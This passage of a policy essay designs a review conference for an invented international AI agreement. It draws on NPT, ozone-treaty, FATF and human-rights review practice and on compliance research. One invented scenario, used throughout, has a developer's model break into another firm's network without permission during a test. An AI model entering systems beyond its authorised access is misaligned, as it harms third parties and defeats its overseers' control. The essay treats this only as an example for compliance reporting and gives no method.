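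The eight rapporteurs have other jobs and cannot do this work without help. The secretariat should give each pair of rapporteurs two analysts, one to sort the questions by commitment and the other to compare dates across the documents. Each pair would also handle four of the sixteen short reports from states without developers.

Any party should be able to ask questions, and outsiders should be able to submit them through the secretariat. In nuclear safety reviews, a third of the parties asked none, so rapporteurs should offer to draft questions for small delegations that describe their concerns in plain language. Developers should attend as part of the host state's delegation and answer for their own conduct, as power companies can at the nuclear reviews in Vienna, because officials would otherwise have to defer many questions.

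### A mandate and a timetable

The following mandate is invented, and would go in the technical annex of the example agreement.

1. The parties elect two rapporteurs for each host state, one from another host state and one from a state without developers. Each serves for two yearly reviews.
2. Rapporteurs act in a personal capacity and take no instructions from any government or developer. They may not be citizens of the state they examine.
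3. No one may serve who has worked for a developer, held its shares or taken its money in the past three years. Rapporteurs may not work for a developer for two years after their term.
4. Rapporteurs may put questions to the host state, its developers and the assigned evaluators, and may ask an evaluator to check a stated fact in a developer's records. They do not see model weights, training methods or raw logs.
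5. Rapporteurs combine questions that overlap. If they drop one, they tell whoever asked it why.
6. Two weeks before the meeting, they send all parties a draft. For each commitment, it sets out what the host state reported, the evidence for and against, the state's answers and any question still open.
7. If the two rapporteurs disagree, the draft contains both views under their names.
8. The host state may correct facts and have its objections printed beside the text. It may not remove a question or a piece of evidence.

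In the invented 2029 review, written questions and outside evidence would be due on 5 May, and answers on 26 May. The rapporteurs would circulate their drafts on 4 June for a meeting opening on 18 June. They would have only nine days after the answers arrived, compared with about two weeks in nuclear safety, but each pair would have one long report to cover instead of a dozen.

| Day | Morning | Afternoon |
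|---|---|---|
| Monday 18 June | Short opening; the sixteen states without developers, four at a time | Closed briefing by the evaluators on the confidential annexes |
| Tuesday 19 June | Host State A | Host State B |
| Wednesday 20 June | Host State C | Host State D |
| Thursday 21 June | Host states supply facts they could not give earlier | Rapporteurs revise their drafts and circulate them by 6 p.m. |
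| Friday 22 June | Parties discuss the revised drafts | Rapporteurs report to the plenary; host states reply |

The Thursday morning session gives a delegation that can't provide a date on Tuesday two days to get it from home, which is usually enough. Without that session, an answer of "we will have to check" would delay the discussion by a year.

Each host state would get three hours. For Host State A, the rapporteurs might allow 15 minutes for its presentation, 50 for the break-in, 30 for Developer B's late evaluation, 30 for the late notice of a training run, 20 for open points from the last review, 20 for other outside evidence and 15 for a final question. The chair should end the presentation on time, because talking for too long is the easiest way for a delegation to avoid questions.

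The order of questions matters too. On the break-in, the rapporteurs would start with factual questions that have one answer, because asking first whether Host State A is satisfied with Developer A's conduct would invite a speech. When did the first alert about the intrusion appear, and when did an engineer open it? The victim's logs show an intrusion on 26 February, so why does the national report give 1 March? Who at Developer A decided not to tell the regulator until 20 March, and what did the regulator do when it found out? The rapporteurs would then ask what has changed since.

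The final question to every host state would be whether any developer in its territory has a covered model that is not in its report, and how the state knows. If Host State A answered only "no", the rapporteurs would record that answer and mark the second part of the question as unanswered.

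## Reaching findings, publishing them and following up

The rapporteurs at the hypothetical June meeting would have drafted a passage on each host state by the last day. Each passage would become a finding only when someone with the authority issued or adopted it. If that required every party's agreement, Host State A could block any sentence about itself.

### When every party must agree

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) adopt their final document by consensus, so a single objection can block it. They last agreed on a substantive document in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

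The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated his first draft early to leave more time for negotiation. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight by its fifth and final version. He dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons programme and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

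They probably also weakened the plans for reviewing their own conduct. Earlier drafts required the five to present national reports to a plenary in every review cycle. The last draft required them to do so only in the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which probably meant one without campaign groups, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

One paragraph was still in brackets on the final day. The United States insisted on the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused them and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet could have put a text to the conference and made the objectors reject it in public, but his choice of wording would have decided whether the United States or Iran took the blame. He withheld the document, telling reporters that he wanted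 to stay neutral.

The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on strengthening the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, with China arguing that nobody should pick parts out of a package (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). A dispute about Iran therefore helped to block unrelated paragraphs on the review process.

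Adopting findings as a package is risky for an AI agreement too. Suppose that each of the four invented host states faces one unwelcome finding, and that each independently has a 50% chance of vetoing it. If all four findings are in one document, the chance that it is adopted is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If the parties decide on each finding separately, they will adopt two of the four on average.

### Whether the failures damage the treaty

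The treaty's legal obligations remained in force after each failure, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in May 2026. The parties also agreed to meet again in 2031. The IAEA's inspections of nuclear material (safeguards) don't depend on a final document, because they rest on its agreements with individual states. Iran's cooperation with those inspections was in dispute at the conference, but a final document would not by itself have given inspectors access.

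Some people therefore think the document is a poor measure of a review. Russia's delegate said that the 2026 conference had fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty even without a document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that deadlock is almost guaranteed when countries ask a consensus body to take sides in a war. It also notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s.

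Elbahtimy rejects the argument that the treaty's daily operation makes an agreed outcome unnecessary, calling it "self-soothing". He argues that treaties get their strength from political authority and governments' continued investment in them, and that three failures in a row show both weakening. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) attributes the damage to weak follow-through as well as to the missing document. Viet himself called the third failure "disastrous". Chatham House shares some of this worry, because each failure makes it harder for governments to justify putting political effort into the treaty.

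Both readings are partly right. The 2026 draft was so weak that adopting it would have revealed little about anyone's compliance, and Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference to it even among the treaty's traditional supporters. But by 2031 the parties will have gone 21 years without agreeing on what the treaty requires them to do next. The harm from this is hard to isolate, because two wars and the expiry of the last American-Russian limits on nuclear arsenals would have strained the treaty anyway.

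The designers of an AI review can avoid much of this problem by recording the examiners' findings even if the parties do not agree on a political declaration.

### Other ways to reach a finding

The rapporteurs could issue the finding on their own authority. They would send a draft to the host state, give it ten days to propose factual corrections, decide which to accept, and publish the finding with the state's reply attached. The conference would discuss the finding but not approve it. No party could block publication, but a powerful state could dismiss the finding as the opinion of two people, and would fight harder over the choice of rapporteurs.

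Alternatively, a finding could stand unless a set number of parties objected. The secretariat would circulate the finding, give the parties two days to object in writing, and count the objections. If the threshold were seven of the 19 parties not under review, the other three host states would need four allies to block a finding. Powerful states would dislike this rule because they could fail to block a finding, and they might demand a lower threshold before they joined.

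The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) protects its assessors' text in a similar way. Under its October 2024 procedures, the FATF plenary can order changes to a country's report only by consensus, so a country that dislikes a sentence has to persuade everyone else to change it. The rule does less to ensure that the report is adopted, because the plenary must still approve it as a whole.

Parties could also exclude the reviewed party from the vote. The ozone treaty does something close to this in its Implementation Committee of ten states. A party involved in a case can join the discussion, but can't take part in drafting or adopting the recommendation. All the parties to the treaty then make the final decision.

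Of these methods, voting probably reduces acceptance the most, because an outvoted government may stop cooperating. Governments therefore often avoid votes that their rules allow. Members of the International Maritime Organization can adopt shipping rules by a two-thirds majority, but they postponed a planned decision on emissions in October 2025 and were still negotiating in late November 2026, according to PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026).

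Excluding a party from the vote also does little good if that party can block the appointment of the people who judge it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that Russia opposed Czechia's candidacy for the Eastern European seat on the ozone committee in November 2025. The committee could not meet until the parties chose Azerbaijan to fill the vacancy in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026)). It may not have lost much time, since it normally meets only twice a year. An AI committee handling incidents would lose more, so its outgoing members should stay until their successors take their seats.

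The mildest option is a chair's summary, in which the chair records in her own name what the delegates said and where they disagreed. Nobody adopts it, and powerful states can accept it easily because it binds them to nothing. But a chair who has to remain acceptable to everyone will be tempted to leave out names, so the summary works best as an addition to findings.

A body that decides by consensus can sometimes avoid deadlock by recording a disagreement in a footnote, but only if the other side tolerates the footnote. In 2026 the NPT's members adopted a procedural section of their report with a footnote stating that some states dissociated themselves from Iran's election as a vice-president, according to a United Nations transcript.

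The example agreement could combine these methods. The rapporteurs would issue findings of fact. Deadlines and follow-up steps would stand unless seven other parties objected. Each government would decide whether to restrict a developer's access to its market. Host states would find this easier to accept than a conference that could vote to ban their companies' products.

### How the ozone treaty deals with a breach

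The parties need a procedure for responding to a finding. Under the ozone treaty's procedure, set out in UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), a government with doubts about another's conduct first sends them to the secretariat with supporting evidence. The other government normally has three months to explain itself. The secretariat can also raise a possible breach it notices while preparing its reports.

A party can also report itself. In 2025 Israel disclosed that it had used 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, in 2024 against a limit of 1.6 tonnes, according to UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations*. Both figures are weighted by the damage HCFCs do to the ozone layer. Israel explained the excess and said it was still working on an action plan.

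The committee then looks for the causes and for "an amicable solution". It may gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. Its report must reach the parties at least six weeks before they meet. UNEP's *Annex V* lists three kinds of measure they can choose from: assistance, cautions and the suspension of specific rights under the treaty.

UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025) shows how the steps are used today. Mali had consumed more than four times its limit of HFCs, another group of refrigerants. The parties gave it until 31 March 2026 to justify a correction to its baseline figures or submit an action plan with dated targets. Mali would keep its good standing and its aid if it did either.

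Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had already explained its breach and filed a plan, but the plan would not bring it back into compliance until 2035. The parties asked for a revised plan, continued its aid and warned that they might cut off its supply of the gases if it failed to comply. Libya had carried out its plan, so the parties closed its case.

North Korea reached the last step. It exceeded its limits in 2019 and agreed to a plan. In 2021 it missed its production target by a hundredth of a tonne, which would hardly have mattered if it had explained why. The committee asked for missing explanations and plans in five recommendations and did not get them. In 2023 North Korea produced 24.77 tonnes of HCFCs against a target of zero. The parties cautioned it in three decisions, then in November 2025 suspended its trade in HCFCs until it returns to compliance or they decide otherwise.

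That sequence gives a party many chances to put things right, but it took six years from the first breach to the suspension, which would be far too slow for AI. An agreement could keep the steps in the same order and allow weeks for an explanation and months for a plan.

Aid also needs adapting. In November 2026 the ozone parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. In an AI agreement, money could help a small state train officials or a new regulator hire engineers, but it would do little to influence a rich host state that was protecting its leading developer.

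### How FATF grades and lists countries

FATF decides more of the consequences in advance. Its assessors grade a country's laws against 40 standards, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". They also grade how well the country's system works in practice on 11 outcomes, from "high" to "low". The grades determine how closely FATF follows up.

The current rules, FATF (2022) as amended in June 2026, give countries three years to fix their deficiencies. The table uses thresholds from the October 2024 text and lists only some of the grounds for each track.

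| Track | Grades that put a country on it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | Better than those below | The country reports on its own progress after three years |
| Enhanced follow-up | One "non-compliant" or five "partially compliant" grades for laws, or one "low" grade for results | Experts analyse the country's report after three years |
| International Co-operation Review Group | Fifteen grades of "partially compliant" or "non-compliant", or six "low" grades for results | Usually a year to improve, then closer monitoring and possible listing |

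The review group gives priority to FATF members, rich countries and others with large financial sectors, because failures there can do the most damage.

Fixed thresholds give a country near one of them a strong reason to contest a single grade.

Each country gets a list of key actions, which the FATF president sends to the responsible minister. Follow-up experts later rate each action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. With a narrow exception, they count only measures in force by the deadline for submitting information. Under that rule, the nuclear reviewers could not have closed Sweden's licensing challenge when its government had only just sent proposals to parliament. The FATF can also reopen a subject if a country later weakens its laws.

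FATF publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them by set dates. For countries on the "blacklist", FATF calls on other countries to apply stricter checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. After FATF's October 2026 meeting, the blacklist contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

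Côte d'Ivoire's case shows how a country gets off FATF's grey list. FATF listed it on 25 October 2024, and the country agreed to a plan covering matters such as bank supervision and investigations. On 19 June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete, so assessors could visit to check that the reforms were working. FATF removed the country on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

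FATF told Vietnam, which was moving too slowly, to make tangible improvements by February 2027 or face unspecified next steps. At the same meeting, members agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

A listing does not itself change any country's law. American banks' duties, for example, come from American law, and the banks use the lists to judge risk. Governments in the example agreement could use the conference's findings in the same way. The conference would need only four grades for each commitment: "met", "met late", "not met" and "compliance not shown".

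### Publishing a finding without spreading danger

FATF publishes its full reports after a further check of their quality and consistency. It adopted its reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025 and scheduled them for release that December (FATF, 2025). It adopted its report on the United States in October 2026, also for publication in December (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). A country that does not allow timely publication becomes subject to the review group.

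A short delay before publication gives reviewers time to correct mistakes, but objections can prolong it. MONEYVAL, a European body that assesses countries against FATF's standards, reported that Latvia's evaluation was still unpublished because two FATF delegations had questioned its quality. The delegations may have been right, but the example agreement should still set a final publication date, such as 30 days after the meeting, and require any unresolved objection to be printed with the text.

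Anyone may request the ozone committee's reports, which leave out confidential information. Other parties can ask for the material behind a recommendation if they protect any confidential information in it. The same arrangement would suit AI findings, provided that the public version always named the party, the commitment, the dates and the grade. Otherwise negotiators could publish a summary that omits the breach itself.

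Many breaches can be explained to the public without dangerous details. An ozone decision gives the country, the chemical, the amount and the limit, which establishes the breach without helping anyone make the chemical. For the invented break-in, the public finding could read: "During a test, Developer A's model entered another firm's network without permission. Both firms have since repaired the flaws." The confidential version would include the vulnerable software, the instructions given to the model and the steps it took.

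If a software flaw had not yet been fixed, the secretariat would withhold the software's name but publish the finding on time. A security specialist at the secretariat would check the text with the victim. The host state could propose cuts on the grounds that already apply to evaluators' reports, but would not make the final decision.

### Two findings under the example agreement

In the invented 2029 review, Host State A missed both of its incident deadlines. Host State D refused to let inspectors into a data centre to confirm when one of its companies, Developer J, started a training run. The rapporteurs could issue these findings.

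| | Host State A | Host State D |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Incident reports: met late. Developer A told the regulator on 20 March, 14 days late. The state told the other parties on 22 March, six days late. Both figures assume that Developer A discovered the break-in on 1 March, which is disputed. | Notice of training runs: compliance not shown. The state refused entry on 7 May. By 21 May it had offered only an official's signed statement of the start date. The rapporteurs do not find that the notice was late. |
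| State's reply | Developer A at first mistook the break-in for a routine test failure. | The site also does military work. |
| Deadline | 31 July: give the assigned evaluator the alert records. 30 September: file an action plan with dated steps. | 31 July: allow a visit under managed access, or supply dated electricity and computing records that an inspector can verify. |
| If the state complies | The secretariat runs an unannounced reporting drill. Rapporteurs close the point in June 2030 if the state and its developers meet both time limits. | Rapporteurs replace the grade with "met" or "met late". |
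| If it does not | The parties issue a caution in June 2030. After another late report, they may suspend the state's right to nominate rapporteurs. | The 2030 examination starts with this point. If the state still refuses, other parties may treat Developer J's models as unevaluated. |

The disputed date affects how late Host State A's report was. If Developer A knew of the intrusion on 26 February, the date in the victim's logs, its report was 17 days late and the state's was nine. The rapporteurs can publish the undisputed part now and correct the figures when they have the alert records.

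The suspension should not cut Host State A off from other countries' incident notices. Without them, its public would be less safe, and people in other countries might be too. Losing the right to nominate rapporteurs would reduce the government's influence somewhat without making an accident more likely.

Either state could stop this process at several points if it had a veto.

| Stage | If every party must agree | Under the invented rules |
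|---|---|---|
| Appointing rapporteurs | Either state can keep a post empty | Outgoing rapporteurs stay until the parties elect successors |
| Wording the finding | A can delete the disputed date, and D can delete "compliance not shown" | The rapporteurs decide and attach the state's reply |
| Setting deadlines | Either state can reject every date | The dates stand unless seven of the other 19 parties object |
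| Publishing | Either state can hold back the text | The secretariat publishes within 30 days |
| Responding to a missed deadline | Either state can block its own caution or suspension | The seven-party rule applies, and each government controls access to its own market |

Host State D could still keep its data centre closed, since no decision rule can force it to grant access. The four host states might also refuse to join without some kind of veto. In that case the other sixteen should offer them a veto over suspensions but leave the rapporteurs in control of the wording of findings. If the conference then failed to agree on a penalty, governments could still act on a published finding, but they could do little if Host State D had deleted it.

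## Judging whether review keeps parties to their commitments

To judge whether a review changed what a party did, an observer needs some idea of what the party would have done without it. If Host State D opened its data centre to inspectors a month after the rapporteurs published their finding, the conference would probably take the credit, but the government might have planned to let inspectors in anyway once the military work there ended. Scholars of international law and politics have argued for more than thirty years about how much difference review procedures make.

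### Management or enforcement

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, take the optimistic view that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Governments sign agreements that mostly suit them, their officials follow established rules because rethinking every decision takes a lot of resources, and they feel some duty to obey the law. When a state does fall short, it is often because the treaty is unclear, the state lacks the means to carry it out, or the necessary changes take longer than the drafters expected.

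Chayes and Chayes treat this as a working assumption because they think nobody can measure compliance in general. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

If they are right, a review conference is close to the ideal remedy. Delegates can agree on what a vague clause means, find out which governments need help, and set a realistic date. The ozone treaty's parties did much of this for Mali when they asked it for a plan with dates and continued its aid.

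Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but doubt that it means much. They imagine a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but plays no more wrong notes than one in a rival district, probably because it has switched to easier pieces. A school board member who counts only wrong notes concludes that rehearsals are useless. Governments similarly choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

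Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If either cheats, the other punishes it by going back to high tariffs. A 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Even a punishment that never ends can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement, so deeper treaties need harsher penalties.

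The naval treaty that the great powers agreed in Washington in the early 1920s set demanding limits for its time, and several parties cheated. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and an Italian and a Japanese cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. American officials missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to the ones they knew about or suspected.

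In world trade, too, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. Under the old system, either side in a dispute could veto the panel's report, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made panel reports and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

Even the ozone treaty may have achieved less than it seems. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the early cuts in CFCs came before governments had ratified it. They concede that some late Cold War arms treaties required large cuts with little enforcement, but the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have cut its arsenal anyway.

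The explanations Chayes and Chayes offer for noncompliance also do not fit the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution well. Its text was clear, its parties had enough time, and governments with greater political capacity did not comply better. That is only one treaty, though, and European regulators in the 1990s had far more experience with air pollution than any regulator has with frontier AI.

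Each account can explain different breaches. Host State A's regulator could not confirm when training runs began because it lacked the records, and a review could help it get them. But if Developer C is hiding an eighth model, it already knows what the agreement requires.

### When restraint pays

For deliberate breaches, the condition for restraint is simple. A party complies when

*G* < *p* × *C*,

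where *G* is its gain from the breach, *p* is the chance that others will expose it and *C* is what exposure would cost. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, for a developer in one of the four host states.

| Breach | Gain, *G* | *p* × *C* without review | *p* × *C* with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident two weeks late | 2 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Using a model internally before its evaluation | 20 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 |
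| Training and using a hidden model | 500 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.4 × 200 = 80 |

A review deters the late report just by making exposure more likely, because someone now compares the dates. A higher chance of exposure would not by itself deter the skipped evaluation, since the expected loss is only 18 (0.6 × 30). The developer complies only if exposure also becomes more damaging, for example because some customers stop buying from it.

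Hiding the model is still worth the risk, because the gain is $500 million and, even if exposure were certain, it would cost only $200 million. If the chance of exposure is 40%, exposure would have to cost more than $1.25 billion to make hiding the model unprofitable. No rapporteur can impose a cost that large, but a government might be able to by closing its market.

A review can also reduce the expected gain from cheating when it shows developers that their rivals are complying. Some developers would cheat mainly because they expect their rivals to. Suppose a breach is worth $20 million if the rival complies, and another $100 million if the rival is cheating, because it keeps the developer from falling behind. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, its expected gain is 20 + 0.5 × 100 = $70 million. If credible review findings lower its estimate to 10%,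 the expected gain falls to $30 million. If the breach has a 50% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the developer $80 million, the expected penalty is $40 million in both cases, so the developer would cheat in the first case and comply in the second.

This probably matters more for AI than the embarrassment of a bad finding. But it works only if the other party's clean result is believable, which it usually won't be for hidden models.

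Delay weakens all of these incentives. In the example agreement, an average of eight months would pass between a breach and the yearly meeting, and by then the developer may have gained most of the benefit of the breach.

### Who joins and who reports

Researchers cannot measure a treaty's effect just by comparing members with non-members, because careful governments are more likely to join. Suppose that 50 of 100 governments are careful and follow good practice 90% of the time, while the other 50 are careless and follow it 30% of the time. If 40 careful and 10 careless governments join a treaty that has no effect, 78% of members will follow good practice, compared with 42% of non-members. The treaty will appear to have raised compliance by 36 percentage points.

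In 2005 the political scientist Jana von Stein asked whether treaties change how states behave or only attract states that would have complied anyway. She re-examined a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad, which earlier researchers had credited with changing members' behaviour. After she accounted for the unmeasured reasons that led governments to make the promise, she found that it had little effect of its own. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* similarly argues that researchers studying the UN Convention Against Torture should model a state's decisions to join and to comply together.

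Governments also select themselves into reporting. Creamer and Simmons found in *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) that whether a government files a report on torture depends heavily on whether its neighbours do, how committed it is to human rights and how capable its institutions are. A government with these advantages might have improved without any review.

The same problem would arise in the example agreement. If Host State B joins because its developers already use outside evaluators, its perfect record in the first year reflects that existing practice, so an observer can't use it to judge the conference's effect.

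### Repeated reviews under the torture convention

The most careful test of a reporting system, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019), deals directly with much of this problem. It followed 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014. Parties report a year after joining and then every four years. A committee of independent experts questions each government in person and publishes recommendations.

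The researchers estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in a given year from characteristics including its wealth, population, institutions, degree of democracy and past human rights record. They then gave more weight to countries whose history of reviews was unlikely given those characteristics, which made reviewed and unreviewed countries more comparable. They measured conduct two years after each review, using a score that combines evidence on torture, killings, disappearances and similar abuses.

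One review had a small estimated effect of 0.150 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the analysis, not distinguishable at all. But a country that went through one more review than an otherwise similar country scored about 0.235 higher. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 in the year its new president was purging the leadership of the army and police.

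The result is encouraging but fragile. If reviewed countries were better than the others by just 0.1 for reasons the researchers could not measure, the effect would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The score also covers more than torture, so part of the change may have other causes. However, countries that had never reported started out with better scores than those that reported, and then fell behind. This makes it less likely that the reporting countries did better only because they were better to begin with.

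Creamer and Simmons think repeated reviews matter because their main audience is in the country under review. Between 2007 and 2014 the committee usually received more than five alternative accounts for every state report, many from campaign groups in that country. Each review also left a more detailed list of recommendations for journalists and legislators to ask about. Creamer and Simmons expect much weaker effects in stable autocracies, where people who use a report against the government may go to prison.

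Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, add three other ways reporting might help: officials may absorb the norms they have to report on, ministries may learn to collect better information, and courts may use the committees' views. They document all three but do not test whether any one of them caused the improvement. They also cite their own earlier work linking repeated reviews to less discrimination against women. Independent replications would make both results more convincing.

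The Paris Agreement should eventually provide a larger test, because nearly every country reports under it and experts can measure emissions. It is too early for that test, because many countries have not yet answered questions on their first reports. The compliance committee's reminders may have brought in some overdue reports, but that does not show that any country has cut emissions as a result.

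### Criticism from friends and rivals

Parties also respond differently depending on who criticises them. In the UN human rights review, a government must publicly accept or decline each recommendation. Across more than 40,000 recommendations from the first two cycles, states were gentler with their strategic partners than with others. But governments accepted critical recommendations from partners more often than substantially identical ones from states with weaker ties.

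The political scientist Rochelle Terman told UChicago News that leaders usually criticise a friend only if they care strongly about the norm, because doing so risks a useful relationship, but they will condemn a rival whatever they believe. Terman also finds that adversaries favour subjects that threaten a government's status and legitimacy, while friends keep to safer ones.

A government can easily accept a recommendation and never carry it out. Friendly governments may also raise points they already know the government under review will accept. The finding still suggests a small change to the example agreement, in which each host state has one rapporteur from a rival bloc. A friendly government should be the one to ask Host State D, in private and in the plenary, to open its data centre.

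Terman's work also suggests that governments have more reason to use accusations politically when violations carry heavier consequences. If a finding could shut a developer out of a large market, rivals of its host state would be tempted to exaggerate the violation, and that state's friends would be tempted to excuse it. Raising *C* could therefore make the findings less reliable, which is another reason to let rapporteurs settle the facts before governments discuss penalties.

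### Whether blacklists cost countries money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the standard example of a body whose review results can hurt the countries reviewed. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that international banks moved money away from countries on FATF's lists. One measure of cross-border bank lending fell by an estimated 14% or so. Listing also significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime.

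A later re-analysis casts doubt on the banking result. The original calculation used only ten of the 47 listed countries because data such as debt and interest rates were missing for the others. When researchers dropped those variables and included all 47, along with 88 countries that FATF had never listed, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Filling the gaps with estimated values did not restore the effect. The researchers also found no evidence that listing reduced foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

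One reason may be that banks have better information. Commercial services sell them risk profiles of individual customers, and a bank that can look up a customer has little use for a warning about the customer's whole country.

But grey-listing may still harm a country's economy. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, uses the exact timing of FATF's announcements to estimate that grey-listing cuts inflows of money by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Countries recover only 40–70% of the loss after they leave the list. Earlier research on payment messages between banks found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad.

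These studies measure different things over different periods, so they do not settle the size of the effect. Some harm seems likely, though probably less than finance ministers fear. That fear may be enough to change laws. One official said that the prospect of a blacklist concentrated minds like a gun to the head. In the condition for restraint, *C* is the cost a party expects, so an exaggerated expectation can deter a breach until someone tests it.

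Changing a law is also easier than changing what banks do. In field experiments, researchers posed as customers with suspicious profiles, and many banks offered them services anyway. Banks in the leading financial centres were among the most likely to do so. A review conference that judged compliance by counting new laws would have missed this gap between law and practice.

### Testing the three commitments

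In these cases, review was associated with better conduct when people at home used the reports, when markets or funders reacted (or governments thought they would), and when the review was repeated. It also helped if outsiders could measure the result and if cheating brought little gain. These conditions come from a handful of systems and nobody has tested them together, but they are a reasonable basis for guessing how the three invented commitments would fare.

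| Condition | Outside evaluation | Incident reports | Notice of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at home use the reports | Yes, for models on sale; few outsiders know about internal ones | Yes; victims, insurers and journalists all want them | Hardly; the notice interests mainly other governments |
| Markets or funders react | Buyers can refuse an unevaluated model | Uncertain; they may punish the developer that reports most honestly | Unlikely; investors may welcome news of a large run |
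| Examination recurs | Yearly, and before each new model | Yearly, and after each incident | Yearly, and before each large run |
| Outsiders can measure the result | Dates yes, quality much less | Yes, if a victim has records | Partly, from chip and electricity records |
| Cheating brings little gain | A few weeks' delay costs little in some cases and a great deal in a close race | Usually, unless the incident would lead to a lawsuit or a ban | Usually, because the agreement allows the run |

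Incident reporting meets the most conditions. The main danger is that the public will think a developer that reported five incidents is worse than one that reported none, when the second may have had incidents and not reported them. Findings should therefore assess the incident separately from how the developer reported it.

The evaluation commitment should work fairly well for models on sale, because customers can ask for the evaluator's report and competitors have a reason to point out a missing one. For internal models, the only likely users of the report are the developer's staff, the regulator and other governments. Developers also gain the most from skipping evaluation of internal models, since a developer that uses a strong model to speed up its own research can benefit from every week it saves.

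Compliance with a commitment to give notice of training runs would probably be high, but host states would deserve little credit for it, because they would only have to send a letter about runs they are allowed to carry out anyway. Downs and colleagues would consider this an easy commitment. Notice is still useful because it gives other governments time to prepare, but a perfect record of notices would not be evidence that the same states would obey a limit on training.

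### How favourable a case AI is

Some features of the industry suit a review. The example agreement has only ten developers, so the conference can discuss each by name every year, which a committee reviewing 150 countries on torture can't do. Frontier developers also get a lot of public attention. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating got coverage as far away as India. Many of the developers' customers are companies and governments that could require a clean finding in their contracts.

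A developer that secretly breaches a commitment may also gain a shorter lead than it hopes. In a work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime American bomb programme. He expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate and rival teams to stay close behind.

But a short lead can be very valuable when progress is fast. If a developer has doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has on some tasks, one month of undisclosed work gains it as much as two months used to. So *G* in the restraint condition is rising, and a review conference can't stop that.

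Secrecy is also harder to overcome in AI than in most of the systems that researchers have studied. Campaign groups could interview prisoners about torture, and scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air, but AI is digital and hard to detect, which Hatz lists among the main objections to copying nuclear institutions. Some of the research she reviews also finds that secrecy damages the trust that cooperation needs. Developers' habit of withholding evidence may therefore make host states more suspicious of one another as well as less informed.

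Hatz describes one account in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, a similar agreement on AI would be unlikely until the major powers agreed on what stability means and why restraint would benefit them. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about guardrails, but they are still far from such an understanding.

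Review seems likely to improve incident reporting and the evaluation of models on sale, where a developer gains little by cheating and outsiders can check. It will not by itself restrain a developer or a government that believes a breach could decide the race. That would take penalties like those Downs and colleagues describe, or much better verification.

### Whether a weak review could do harm

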